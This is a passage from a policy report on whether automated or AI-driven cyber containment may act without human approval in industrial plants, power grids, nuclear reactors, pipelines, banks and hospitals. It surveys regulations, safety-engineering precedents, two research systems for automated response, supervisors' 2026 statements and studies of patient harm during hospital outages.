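The rule restricts what a containment action may do to the plant, but it does not require human approval. A security analyst who isolates the wrong PLC by hand violates the rule just as software would. To follow it, somebody has to decide beforehand which functions are essential. Rockwell Automation's *Develop Secure High Availability Systems*, a manual from a large maker of controllers, gives only general categories and leaves customers to identify the essential functions of their own plants. A security software vendor knows even less about a customer's process than the controller maker does.

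CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment from one of the EU's official standards bodies, would revise the clause on essential functions in the European version of the component standard. The revision is part of aligning the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers could then use the standard to show that their products meet that law.

### The December 2025 principles for AI

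CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells industrial operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". It cites safety and latency (an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls). CISA wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

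"Limit" is weaker than "prohibit". The agencies do not say whether isolating a controller counts as active control, but it probably does if it changes how the equipment operates, as it did with the pump. Software that only copies network traffic and raises alerts is passive.

The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". These models can invent plausible but false information that an operator might act on. The agencies also write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety".

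Some of the technical advice would restrict a containment agent more than the sentence about human approval does. CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. An agent connected this way can detect an attack on a PLC but can't reach the PLC to isolate it. The agencies do mention autonomous defence, but as an example of activity on the business network, above the control systems. This would include an AI agent that isolates office laptops at a power company.

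When AI affects a process, the agencies want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which they would need most after a bad isolation.

All of this is voluntary. Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks contributed to the document, so its caution comes partly from companies that sell automated defence.

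### Who must be in charge of grids, reactors and pipelines

The binding rules are older and rarely mention AI. They assign responsibility for the physical system to particular people.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, the company that runs part of the grid, to "act to maintain the reliability" of its area, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as "a command by operating personnel". Generating companies and local distributors must comply unless the instruction is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Another standard requires the people giving these commands to hold a NERC certificate.

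An agent that cut a substation off from its control centre would therefore prevent a certified operator from doing a job that the operator's company is legally required to do. NERC does not explicitly prohibit this, and its cyber security standards leave owners considerable choice. For the most important control systems, CIP-007 lets an owner either limit failed logins or generate an alert after too many. CIP-015, which federal regulators approved in 2025, requires owners to monitor traffic inside their control networks, detect anomalies and evaluate them to decide what to do next. Neither standard requires software to contain an attack.

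Nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring a human decision. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.54, the company running a reactor "may not permit the manipulation of the controls" by anyone except licensed operators and supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the nuclear reaction. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

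A less familiar paragraph of the same rule, which matters more for containment, covers other equipment that may affect the reactor's power, such as the pumps that feed water to the reactor or its steam generators. People may operate this equipment "only with the knowledge and consent" of the licensed operator at the controls. If a security tool disconnected a pump's controller without the operator's prior agreement, the company would have difficulty showing that it had complied. The rule was written with people turning valves in mind, so applying it to security software is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

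Part 53, the commission's newer framework for advanced reactors, relaxes this for plants that need less human action. In the version proposed in October 2024, a plant that could remain safe in an accident without any human action could use operators with a general licence instead of individual licences. It could also adjust its output automatically to follow demand, provided that an operator or an automatic system could immediately refuse a change that threatened safety. The commission would thus allow more automation where the plant's physical design makes human action unnecessary, so software that is good at detecting intruders would not be enough to qualify a plant.

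The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing cyber security directives for pipelines after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The versions in force since 2022 require operators of the most important pipelines to have "mitigation measures or manual controls to ensure industrial control systems can be isolated" when an attack on office systems threatens the pipeline. Operators must also separate their office and industrial control networks well enough for each to keep working if an attacker compromises the other. Their incident plans must provide for prompt containment of infected machines and name, by position, the people responsible for each measure. They also need a cyber security coordinator whom the government can reach at any hour.

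TSA therefore requires pipeline operators to be able to isolate their control networks, but lets them decide whether a person or a machine does it. TSA intends this isolation to separate the control network from the office network, as in the third option at the chemical works, while keeping the controllers connected to the people who run the pipeline.

### Machines that must act without approval

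Engineers and regulators in the same industries have long required some equipment to act automatically, usually because the damage would be complete before a person could respond.

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. When it detects a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, typically within a tenth of a second. A longer delay could destroy equipment or make generators across the region fall out of sync.

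When customers use more power than generators supply, the grid's frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding prevents this by using relays to cut off blocks of customers. In continental Europe, the first mandatory step comes at 49 hertz, 1 hertz below normal, and EU rules require the relays to operate within 0.15 seconds.

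Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, which are separate sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state when it exceeds a limit. The time they have to respond depends on how quickly the hazard develops. If a burner in an industrial furnace goes out, for instance, unburnt gas can collect and explode. The US furnace standard allows the flame detector about four seconds to respond. Safety analysts also count on people for slower hazards, but they commonly treat an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator has at least ten minutes.

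US nuclear design rules say that a reactor's protection system must "initiate automatically" the equipment that keeps the fuel within its limits. Once a protective action starts, operators must let it run to completion. Safety analyses do not count on human action to prevent an accident until a set time has passed. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems to handle faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. The EPR, a large European reactor design, relies on no operator action in the control room for the first 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for the first hour. The United States has no single figure, but its regulator looks more closely at a plant's proposal to use manual action as a backup for a digital protection system if the operators would have less than 30 minutes to spare.

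| Event | Who or what acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | Relay and circuit breaker | Typically within 0.1 seconds |
| Grid frequency falls to 49 hertz in continental Europe | Load-shedding relay | At most 0.15 seconds |
| Reactor exceeds a safety limit | Protection system, which inserts the control rods | A few seconds |
| Furnace flame goes out | Flame detector, which shuts off the fuel | About 4 seconds to respond |
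| Process alarm that counts as a safeguard | Operator | At least 10 minutes available |
| Rupture of a newer large US pipeline | Operator or automatic valve | Valves closed within 30 minutes of identifying the rupture |
| Accident at an EPR | Operator in the control room | No action relied on for 30 minutes |
| Accident at an EPR | Operator elsewhere in the plant | No action relied on for 60 minutes |

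The nuclear rule deals with approval delay in an unusual way. Designers build the plant so that it can wait half an hour, which gives operators time to find out what has happened instead of requiring them to decide faster. A control network that can run safely in island mode gives a security team time to investigate in the same way.

### Whether a containment agent meets the same conditions

Speed is one reason engineers allow relays and safety systems to act automatically, and a containment agent would easily qualify on that basis. But engineers also require these systems to meet several other conditions, which agents meet less well.

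The first is a narrow function. A relay takes a few measurements at one place and can only disconnect the line. An AI agent investigating an alert may draw on thousands of log entries and choose among many actions on many machines. An owner can limit the agent to a single action at a single point, but then has little need for an agent that chooses its own steps.

Engineers also need to know how the device fails. In the 2003 blackout, a relay in Ohio registered heavy load on a line as a distant short circuit and disconnected the line at 4:05 p.m., which started the cascade. NERC later required owners to set such relays to allow much heavier loads, usually one and a half times the line's rating. Engineers could correct the error by changing a setting because they understood what the relay had measured. An AI agent's wrong decision may have no single cause, and retraining the agent to fix one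 error may introduce another.

Unlike lightning, an attacker can fake an alert. Attackers also target safety systems. In 2017, attackers placed malicious software, later named TRITON, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' redundant processors disagreed during a check, so the system shut the plant down. The shutdown was costly but safe, because the designers had planned for a fault in the controllers themselves.

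Testing is the third condition. NERC requires owners to test relays at least every six years, or every twelve if the relays monitor themselves, and to investigate within 120 days whether a breaker operated because of a protection error. Safety systems have numerical targets; at the second of four integrity levels, for example, a safety function may fail at most once in every hundred times the plant needs it. Engineers estimate how often it will fail from component failure rates and regular tests. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an agent facing attacks not yet invented, and each update to the agent would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

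The last condition is a defined safe state. A disconnected power line is safe, and so is a furnace with its fuel shut off. A reactor with its control rods inserted still needs cooling, so designers provide it. An isolated PLC generally has no such state. In the caustic soda example, leaving the pump running put the tank at risk, and stopping the pump put the production line at risk.

Even a well-defined safe state can cause problems. On 9 August 2019, Britain's load-shedding relays cut off about 1.1 million customers after the sudden loss of several generators. The relays worked as intended, and all the customers had power again within about 45 minutes. But the drop in frequency had also shut down some modern trains near London, and many could not move until a technician arrived.

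A much simpler containment device could pass all four tests. Suppose a power plant fits a switch that cuts the link to the office network when it detects one of a few known types of malware crossing it. The switch has one function, its failures are easy to list, and staff can test it during planned maintenance. The safe state is island mode, in which the plant has proven able to run for a day. A false isolation would then interrupt some production reports and remote support. Automatic containment in a plant is easiest to justify at this boundary with the office network, and it does not require AI.

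### An agent that resets controllers

Researchers are nevertheless trying to automate responses inside the control network. Le and Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, observe that existing guidelines leave most response decisions to human operators. They trained a software agent to make these decisions using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give the best results.

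The replica plant has two water tanks, each with its own PLC, and three computers that staff use to supervise them. An attacker starts in the office network and has to find a supervisory computer, break into it and learn how it controls the tanks before tampering with them. The agent cannot observe these steps directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, covering traffic between the networks and to and from individual machines, and uses them to estimate how far the attacker has got.

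It then chooses one of seven options: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. Each reset removes the attacker's access but restarts the equipment, which may briefly interrupt the plant.

The agent tries to keep its total penalty low over 100 periods of 30 seconds, or 50 minutes. Each tank that the attacker has tampered with adds 10 points per period. A supervisory computer adds 1.5 points once the attacker has broken in and 3.5 once the attacker has learned to control the tanks from it. Resetting a computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12.

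For comparison, the researchers used a simpler strategy whose decisions depend heavily on these numbers. It resets a tank process when the estimated probability of tampering, multiplied by 10, exceeds the 3-point penalty for a reset, which means whenever that probability is above 30%. If the penalty were 10 points, the strategy would never reset a tank.

To train the agent, Le and Stadler attacked the replica over 40,000 periods, about 14 days, and recorded how each attack step changed the traffic. They then tested the agent in the replica against three kinds of attacker: one that took the shortest route to the tanks, one that explored first, and one that avoided recently reset machines. The best version of the agent kept 500 guesses about the state of the plant and updated them each period. It performed almost as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did.

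That is a good result for a program working from six packet counts, but the conditions favoured the agent. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real defender would not have. The measurements were also limited, because estimating how traffic depends on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million observations. The researchers instead estimated only how it depends on the attacker's current action.

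The more serious limits are in how the model represents the physical process. Every action takes effect immediately, and resetting a tank process returns it to normal. Restarting a real tank's controls would not recover spilled liquid, and operators may be unable to monitor the tank until the restart finishes. Le and Stadler say their work does not yet consider operational safety or show that the agent would work in other plants. They plan to add safety constraints and test the approach on industrial equipment with a partner.

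Pogorelec suggests a more modest use for the research. A console could show operators the estimated probability that an attacker has broken into each machine. This would shorten the investigation and leave operators to decide whether to reset a machine.

### A catalogue of safe actions

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) starts from the safety constraints. Its proposed system, ADS-OT, also uses reinforcement learning and works from uncertain evidence, but the learning program can only recommend actions, and a separate layer decides whether to carry them out.

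The system may use only actions that people have written into a catalogue beforehand. Each entry states which equipment the action affects, what it achieves, its side effects, who must approve it, how long it may last, how to reverse it and what to record. For example, increasing the logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes is specific enough to be an entry, but "block suspicious traffic" is too vague.

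An entry for the chemical works might allow the system to cut the link to the office network for up to four hours. It would list the loss of production reports as a side effect, require the shift supervisor's approval, and explain how to restore the link. Whoever wrote a separate entry for isolating the PLC would have to say what happens to the pump, and would probably discover the problem before any attack.

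Before the system acts, a second program called a safety shield checks the recommendation against fixed rules. The rules forbid actions such as unauthorised changes to safety systems, and changes to network segments during an emergency unless someone has approved them in advance. If the recommendation breaks a rule, the system takes a harmless action instead, such as continuing to monitor. The shield does not learn and should be simpler than the program it checks, so engineers can test it separately. In this respect it resembles a conventional safety system and comes closer to meeting the conditions for automatic protection than the KTH agent does.

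Ghanem recommends that a plant first run the system in an advisory mode and record which recommendations its operators accept. The plant may later automate passive, reversible steps such as extra logging or decoy files. Operators must still approve high-impact actions unless they have authorised them in advance for a specific emergency. He calls this "human on the loop", although under the NCSC's definitions a person who approves each action beforehand is "in the loop".

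He tested ADS-OT in a simulated factory with 120 employees and 74 industrial devices, 12 of them PLCs. The simulation ran 1,000 attacks, and all four strategies followed the same safety rules.

| Strategy | Attacks that reached the process | Average time to detection | Average time to containment | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 310 minutes | 9 |
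| Stronger fixed controls | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Automatic rules with thresholds | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 145 minutes | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 90 minutes | 11 |

The comparison with threshold rules is the most useful because those rules also adapt automatically. ADS-OT let through fewer than half as many attacks as the rules did and raised half as many false alarms, since it combined weak signals before acting. These results are preliminary because the factory is illustrative, the learning program trained on scenarios like those it would face, and the simulation assumed reliable monitoring data. Ghanem names trials in realistic test plants as the next step.

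In his results, ADS-OT contained attacks an average of 220 minutes sooner than the existing controls and detected them 145 minutes sooner. This suggests that earlier detection accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain, although the two averages may cover slightly different sets of attacks. The results do not show separately how long operators took to approve actions. Much of the earlier detection came from closer monitoring of logins and engineering computers, which a plant can automate without giving software control of its pumps.

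## Finance and health care

Isolating the wrong system at a bank may delay payments by an hour, but the bank can still send them and compensate its customers. The same mistake at a hospital may delay a blood test, and the hospital can't always undo the resulting harm. Both sectors are heavily regulated, but financial law focuses on making systems easy to disconnect, while hospital rules focus on continuing care when systems fail.

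### Isolation under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, exchanges and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 9(4)(b), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025), firms must manage their networks with suitable techniques. Automatic isolation is optional, since these techniques "may include implementing automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets".

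A second, mandatory provision in the same article requires firms to design their network connections so that they can cut or segment them instantaneously, especially where financial processes depend on one another. A bank could comply with a switch that only a person may operate, but the switch is of little use if that person takes 45 minutes to decide. Article 11 also requires firms to activate their containment plans "without delay". A supervisor could cite that phrase against a slow approval process, although DORA sets no time limit in minutes.

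The technical standards that the European Union adopted under DORA in 2024 require firms to have measures to temporarily isolate parts of a network and individual devices where necessary. Firms' response plans must state the conditions that start and end each plan, and any exceptions. Firms must also rank alerts so that staff can handle incidents within the firm's own target times, day and night.

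The rules on change control require the people who approve a change to a system or its security settings to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. A new firewall rule is such a change, so the rules, read literally, would require a second person to approve many containment actions first, which could make containment very slow. However, the standards also let firms document, assess and approve emergency changes after making them. The standards don't say whether an isolation counts as an emergency change, but a bank can avoid dispute by classifying it as one in its own procedures.

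For some firms, the standards also limit how long a false isolation can last. A central counterparty, or clearing house, stands between the buyer and seller in a trade and guarantees that both get what they are owed. Its continuity policy must set a maximum recovery time of two hours for critical functions. Central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, have the same two-hour limit, and exchanges must be able to resume trading in about two hours. These limits apply whatever caused the disruption, so a clearing house can tolerate automatic isolation of a critical system only if it can reconnect that system, or switch to its second site, in well under two hours.

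The limits are strict because other firms depend on these systems. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2024), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, cites two ransomware attacks from 2023 as examples. One hit ION Group, a supplier of trading software, and the other ICBC Financial Services, a New York broker that settles trades in US government bonds. ICBC said it disconnected the affected systems as soon as it discovered the attack. It could not settle trades normally and, according to Reuters, temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion. The attack was real, but isolating the same systems because of a false alert could have had a similar effect until they were reconnected.

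Under DORA, the management body, usually the board, bears ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk, assigns roles and approves the response plans. DORA doesn't specify who may isolate a system, but the board remains responsible even if software or an outside company makes that decision. The board's position is much the same as under NIS2, except that DORA explicitly suggests automatic isolation.

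### Trading systems that must stop themselves

For more than a decade, financial regulators have required automated systems to block trades without waiting for human approval. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers that have direct access to a market or give it to customers. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's software must check it against preset credit or capital limits, and against price and size limits that catch obvious errors. If the order breaks a limit, the software rejects it.

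The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through the broker therefore can't raise its own limit when an order is rejected. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital showed what can happen without controls that can stop orders. On 1 August 2012, the American broker started using new trading software, which it had installed correctly on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had capital limits but hadn't connected them to anything that could stop an order.

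Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which spread the fault to those servers. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the cause first.

Under EU rules, an automated trading system can stop itself but may need a person to restart it. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. When the count reaches a preset number, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

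The same standard requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. The function need not be automatic, because the standard does not specify what must trigger it. The standard also assumes that particular people have access to the function. Compliance staff must at all times either have access or be able to reach someone who does. Monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event, so a person can use the function quickly.

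| Stop | What triggers it | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits, SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker's software | The broker, never its customer |
| Order limits, EU standard | The trading firm's software | A designated person, for one specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has checked it |
| Throttle on repeated trades, EU standard | The trading firm's software, after a preset number of runs | A designated member of staff |
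| Kill function, EU standard | Usually a person with access | The firm, under its own procedures |

In the two EU rows with automatic triggers, a machine may halt trading on its own, but a person must allow trading to continue. Security teams could divide decisions the same way. If software isolates a server and an analyst must approve its reconnection, a delay in approval no longer helps the attacker, although it prolongs any mistaken isolation.

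The trading rules are weaker support for automatic containment in general. An order limit reacts to a simple measurement, as a limit on failed logins or a protective relay does, whereas malware detection is probabilistic. Isolating a payment server by mistake also holds up thousands of customers, while wrongly rejecting an order usually blocks only one trade.

### What financial supervisors asked for in 2026

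The UK authorities were among the first to respond to the new AI models. In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that current models could already do more than a skilled attacker, and much faster. They considered it essential for firms to be able to contain and respond to such attacks effectively, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance* reports that they also mentioned automated and AI-supported defences.

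The statement created no new duties, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret existing rules. A British bank that still relies on a long chain of approvals at night should expect questions about that chain.

The EU's warning followed on 25 June. According to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), AI models can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where human experts used to need days or weeks. This is the time defenders have to fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it, so it has little to do with delays in approving containment. Most of the supervisors' advice in 2026 was also about finding and fixing flaws faster.

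A footnote in the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes the choice firms face if AI produces more incidents than staff can handle. They must either accept that attackers will have more time inside their systems or allow an immediate automatic response that may interrupt the business. The ESRB doesn't recommend one over the other. In another footnote, it acknowledges that the testing and change procedures required by regulators may slow defenders down.

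The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went furthest in asking for action. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the banks' chief executives in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) and gave them until 31 October to submit action plans. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110. Buch wrote that AI defences can help banks keep pace with AI attacks if banks deploy them with "appropriate governance, validation and human oversight".

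Buch did not ask for a person to approve each action. Oversight can mean watching a tool and being able to stop it, as in the AI Act. She also suggested exercises with high-speed, high-volume attacks, which would let a bank measure how long its own approvals take. The ECB plans to share conclusions from the action plans with the banks.

Marlene Amstad, president of the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, said that banks and their regulators need to adopt AI security tools much faster, according to Republic World's *AI Is Making Banks More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks, Swiss Financial Regulator Warns*. Her example was fixing software flaws, so her remarks are not evidence that she wants less human approval of containment.

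American supervisors have come closest to asking about human approval. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October based on unnamed sources, describes questions to banks from the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. The questions cover whether banks use AI agents to respond to threats, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how banks can shut the agents down. All three agencies declined to comment.

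The regulators were only gathering information at that stage and had imposed no specific requirements, according to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of the same Reuters report. A supervisor's question can still influence a bank even without a rule, because the bank may guess which answer the supervisor prefers. The OCC has since released a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

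Supervisors have also pushed for measures that would make isolation less disruptive. Vesti.bg reports that the UK authorities are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, in which a spare, independent system can take over if an attacker compromises the main one. In the euro area, supervisors want banks to be able to switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Spare systems are expensive, but a bank that has one loses much less when it isolates the wrong server, so it has less reason to wait for approval.

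### Hospital law and hospital custom

Many hospitals require security teams to get a clinician's agreement before disconnecting a medical device. This requirement usually comes from local policy. The main laws on hospitals and devices require planning and safe design, but let hospitals decide who approves disconnecting a device.

In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to respond to security incidents and limit their harm. It also requires them to have a contingency plan that includes a way to keep critical processes running in an emergency. None of these requirements calls for a clinician to approve containment.

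One HIPAA provision does restrict what containment software may do, because it requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information in an emergency. Software that locks a doctor's account at night could keep the doctor from seeing records of a patient's allergies or current drugs. Many hospitals therefore keep "break-glass" accounts, which give staff emergency access and record who used it. Automatic account locks are much easier to justify where staff have such an account and know how to use it.

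Medical device law mostly binds manufacturers. Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws and show that their devices are reasonably secure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also advises them to design devices whose critical functions keep working even when an attacker has compromised part of the device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers specify the security measures that a device needs to run as intended. If a manufacturer follows these rules well, its infusion pump will keep delivering a drug after losing its network connection, but the hospital still has to find out whether the pump will do so.

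England comes closer to legally requiring a clinician's involvement. NHS England treats its standard DCB0160 as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Organisations that deploy health IT must assess the risks to patients and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The officer reviews the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Software that can isolate a drug-chart server arguably belongs in that assessment, because it could make the charts unavailable. The clinician would then approve the arrangement in advance but have no role during an incident.

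The rest is voluntary or customary. The international standard IEC 80001-1 describes how a hospital should manage the risks of connecting medical devices to a network, weighing safety and effectiveness along with security. An FDA-funded playbook for medical device incidents, by the research organisation MITRE, recommends including clinicians and clinical engineers in the response. Clinical engineers maintain a hospital's medical equipment and often know what a device will do without its network, even when the security team doesn't.

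Hospitals commonly apply this advice by excluding medical devices from automatic isolation and requiring security staff to call clinical engineering before disconnecting one. These rules are sensible for a ventilator or a bedside monitor. But if they cover everything labeled as medical, they can also prevent or delay the isolation of a compromised Windows computer that only stores old scans, which an attacker can use to reach other systems.

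In July 2015, after researchers found that an attacker could remotely change the dose delivered by Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump and, until they could replace it, to disconnect it from the network. It warned that staff would then have to update the drug settings on each pump by hand, which was laborious and prone to error. The FDA knew of no attacks on patients, but it judged the risk of one serious enough to recommend disconnection despite these drawbacks.

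Planning for a long outage matters as much as deciding whether to cause one. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them to prepare to work for four weeks or longer without technology critical to life and safety. A clearing house plans to resume operations within two hours because it can pay for a second site, while a hospital often has to rely on paper and extra staff.

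### Patient harm during outages

There is good evidence that cyberattacks on hospitals disrupt care, and some evidence that patients die as a result. It is much harder to tell how much of the harm comes from disconnecting systems, because most studies measure the combined effects of the attack and the response.

The WannaCry ransomware worm, which reached hospitals around the world in May 2017, gives some idea of the scale of precautionary disconnection. England's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm infected only 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption, in part because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Some of those shutdowns may have prevented an infection, so it would be wrong to count them all as false isolations.

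In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019), Saira Ghafur and colleagues used national hospital records to compare the week of the attack with ordinary weeks. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. The researchers found no increase in deaths, but noted that mortality is a crude measure of harm, since a patient can suffer from a delayed diagnosis without dying that week.

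A larger American study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), did find extra deaths. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay linked a database of ransomware attacks to insurance claims for Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17–25% in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, roughly four in 100 died there, compared with about three in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

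That estimate is somewhat uncertain, because deaths in hospital are rare enough that small errors in the comparison could change it noticeably, and claims data include little about how each patient died. It is still plausible, because patients already in hospital are the ones who suddenly lose monitoring, test results and drug charts. The study covers both systems that attackers encrypted and systems that staff shut down, so it can't show how many patients quicker or narrower containment would have saved.

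Hospitals that nobody attacked can also suffer. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a ransomware attack disabled a neighbouring hospital group for about a month in 2021. They compared nearly 20,000 visits from the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks after it began and the four weeks after that. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), they report these changes from the first period to the second:

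| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The study had no control group from another city, so other causes could explain part of the increase, but the timing closely matches the attack. A later study of cardiac arrests at the same neighbouring hospitals reported that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The 4.5% represents one of 22 patients, so a few different outcomes would change it greatly. Both studies suggest that a hospital counting only its own patients will underestimate the harm from a false isolation, because diverting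 ambulances shifts harm to neighbouring hospitals.

Investigations of individual deaths after cyberattacks have reached different conclusions. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital diverted her ambulance to another city. Prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood result during the attack was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

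Outages without an attacker are a better guide to the harm a false isolation could cause. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports from a large American health system and found 76 linked to periods when the patient record system was down. Nearly half concerned laboratory tests. In 46% of the 76 reports, staff either had no procedure for working without the system or had not followed it. Staff don't report every incident, so 76 is probably an undercount, but the 46% shows that preparation can prevent some of the harm.

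The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 is an even closer parallel, because security software caused the outage. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning hospital networks from outside for another project, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or about a third. At least a fifth of the interrupted services, such as access to records and fetal monitoring, directly concerned patients. The researchers could detect that a service had stopped responding, but not whether anyone was harmed. CrowdStrike disputed the findings.

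### The same alert on a payment server and an infusion-pump gateway

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. security software at a bank and at a hospital raises the same alert, that an unfamiliar program has logged in to a server with an administrator's password and is probing the machines around it. The alert has an even chance of being true. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The bank's server sends customers' payments to other banks. A standby server at a second site can take over in four minutes. If the main server handles 1,200 payments a minute, isolating it affects 4,800 payments. Most would wait in a queue and go out late, but some instant euro payments would fail because EU law requires them to arrive within ten seconds, and those customers would have to try again.

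Waiting for approval could cost far more. In February 2016, criminals inside Bangladesh Bank's network sent 35 fraudulent payment instructions just before the bank's weekend. They moved $81 million to accounts in the Philippines, and Bangladesh never recovered most of the money. If an intruder sends 30 payments of €50,000 during a 45-minute wait for approval, the bank loses €1.5 million. Under the decision rule given earlier, with a reviewer who rejects no true alerts and catches four false alarms in five, the bank should isolate the server at once unless a false isolation would cost more than about €1.9 million, which is more than four minutes of late payments at night would cost.

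If the software detects the same program on the standby server and isolates that server too, payments stop altogether. The bank can let the software isolate one server and require a person to approve isolating the second.

At the hospital, the alert concerns the gateway for its infusion pumps. This server sends each pump its drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits, and passes on doctors' orders. It also returns a record of each infusion to the patient's chart and forwards pump alarms to nurses' phones. The pumps store a copy of the library, so they keep running if the gateway goes offline. But nurses must then enter every new dose by hand, and a nurse down the corridor may miss an alarm that sounds only at the bedside.

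The harm from a false isolation grows the longer it lasts. If nurses change 40 infusions an hour and get one manual entry in 200 wrong, they make an error about every five hours. Ten minutes without the gateway therefore adds very little risk from wrong entries, though missed alarms become dangerous sooner. A whole night adds about two errors, some of which the pumps' dose limits will catch.

Waiting can also cause physical harm, because an intruder who controls the gateway could alter the drug library so that pumps accept an overdose. The decision rule offers limited help here because the hospital would have to assign a value to both an overdose and a missed alarm.

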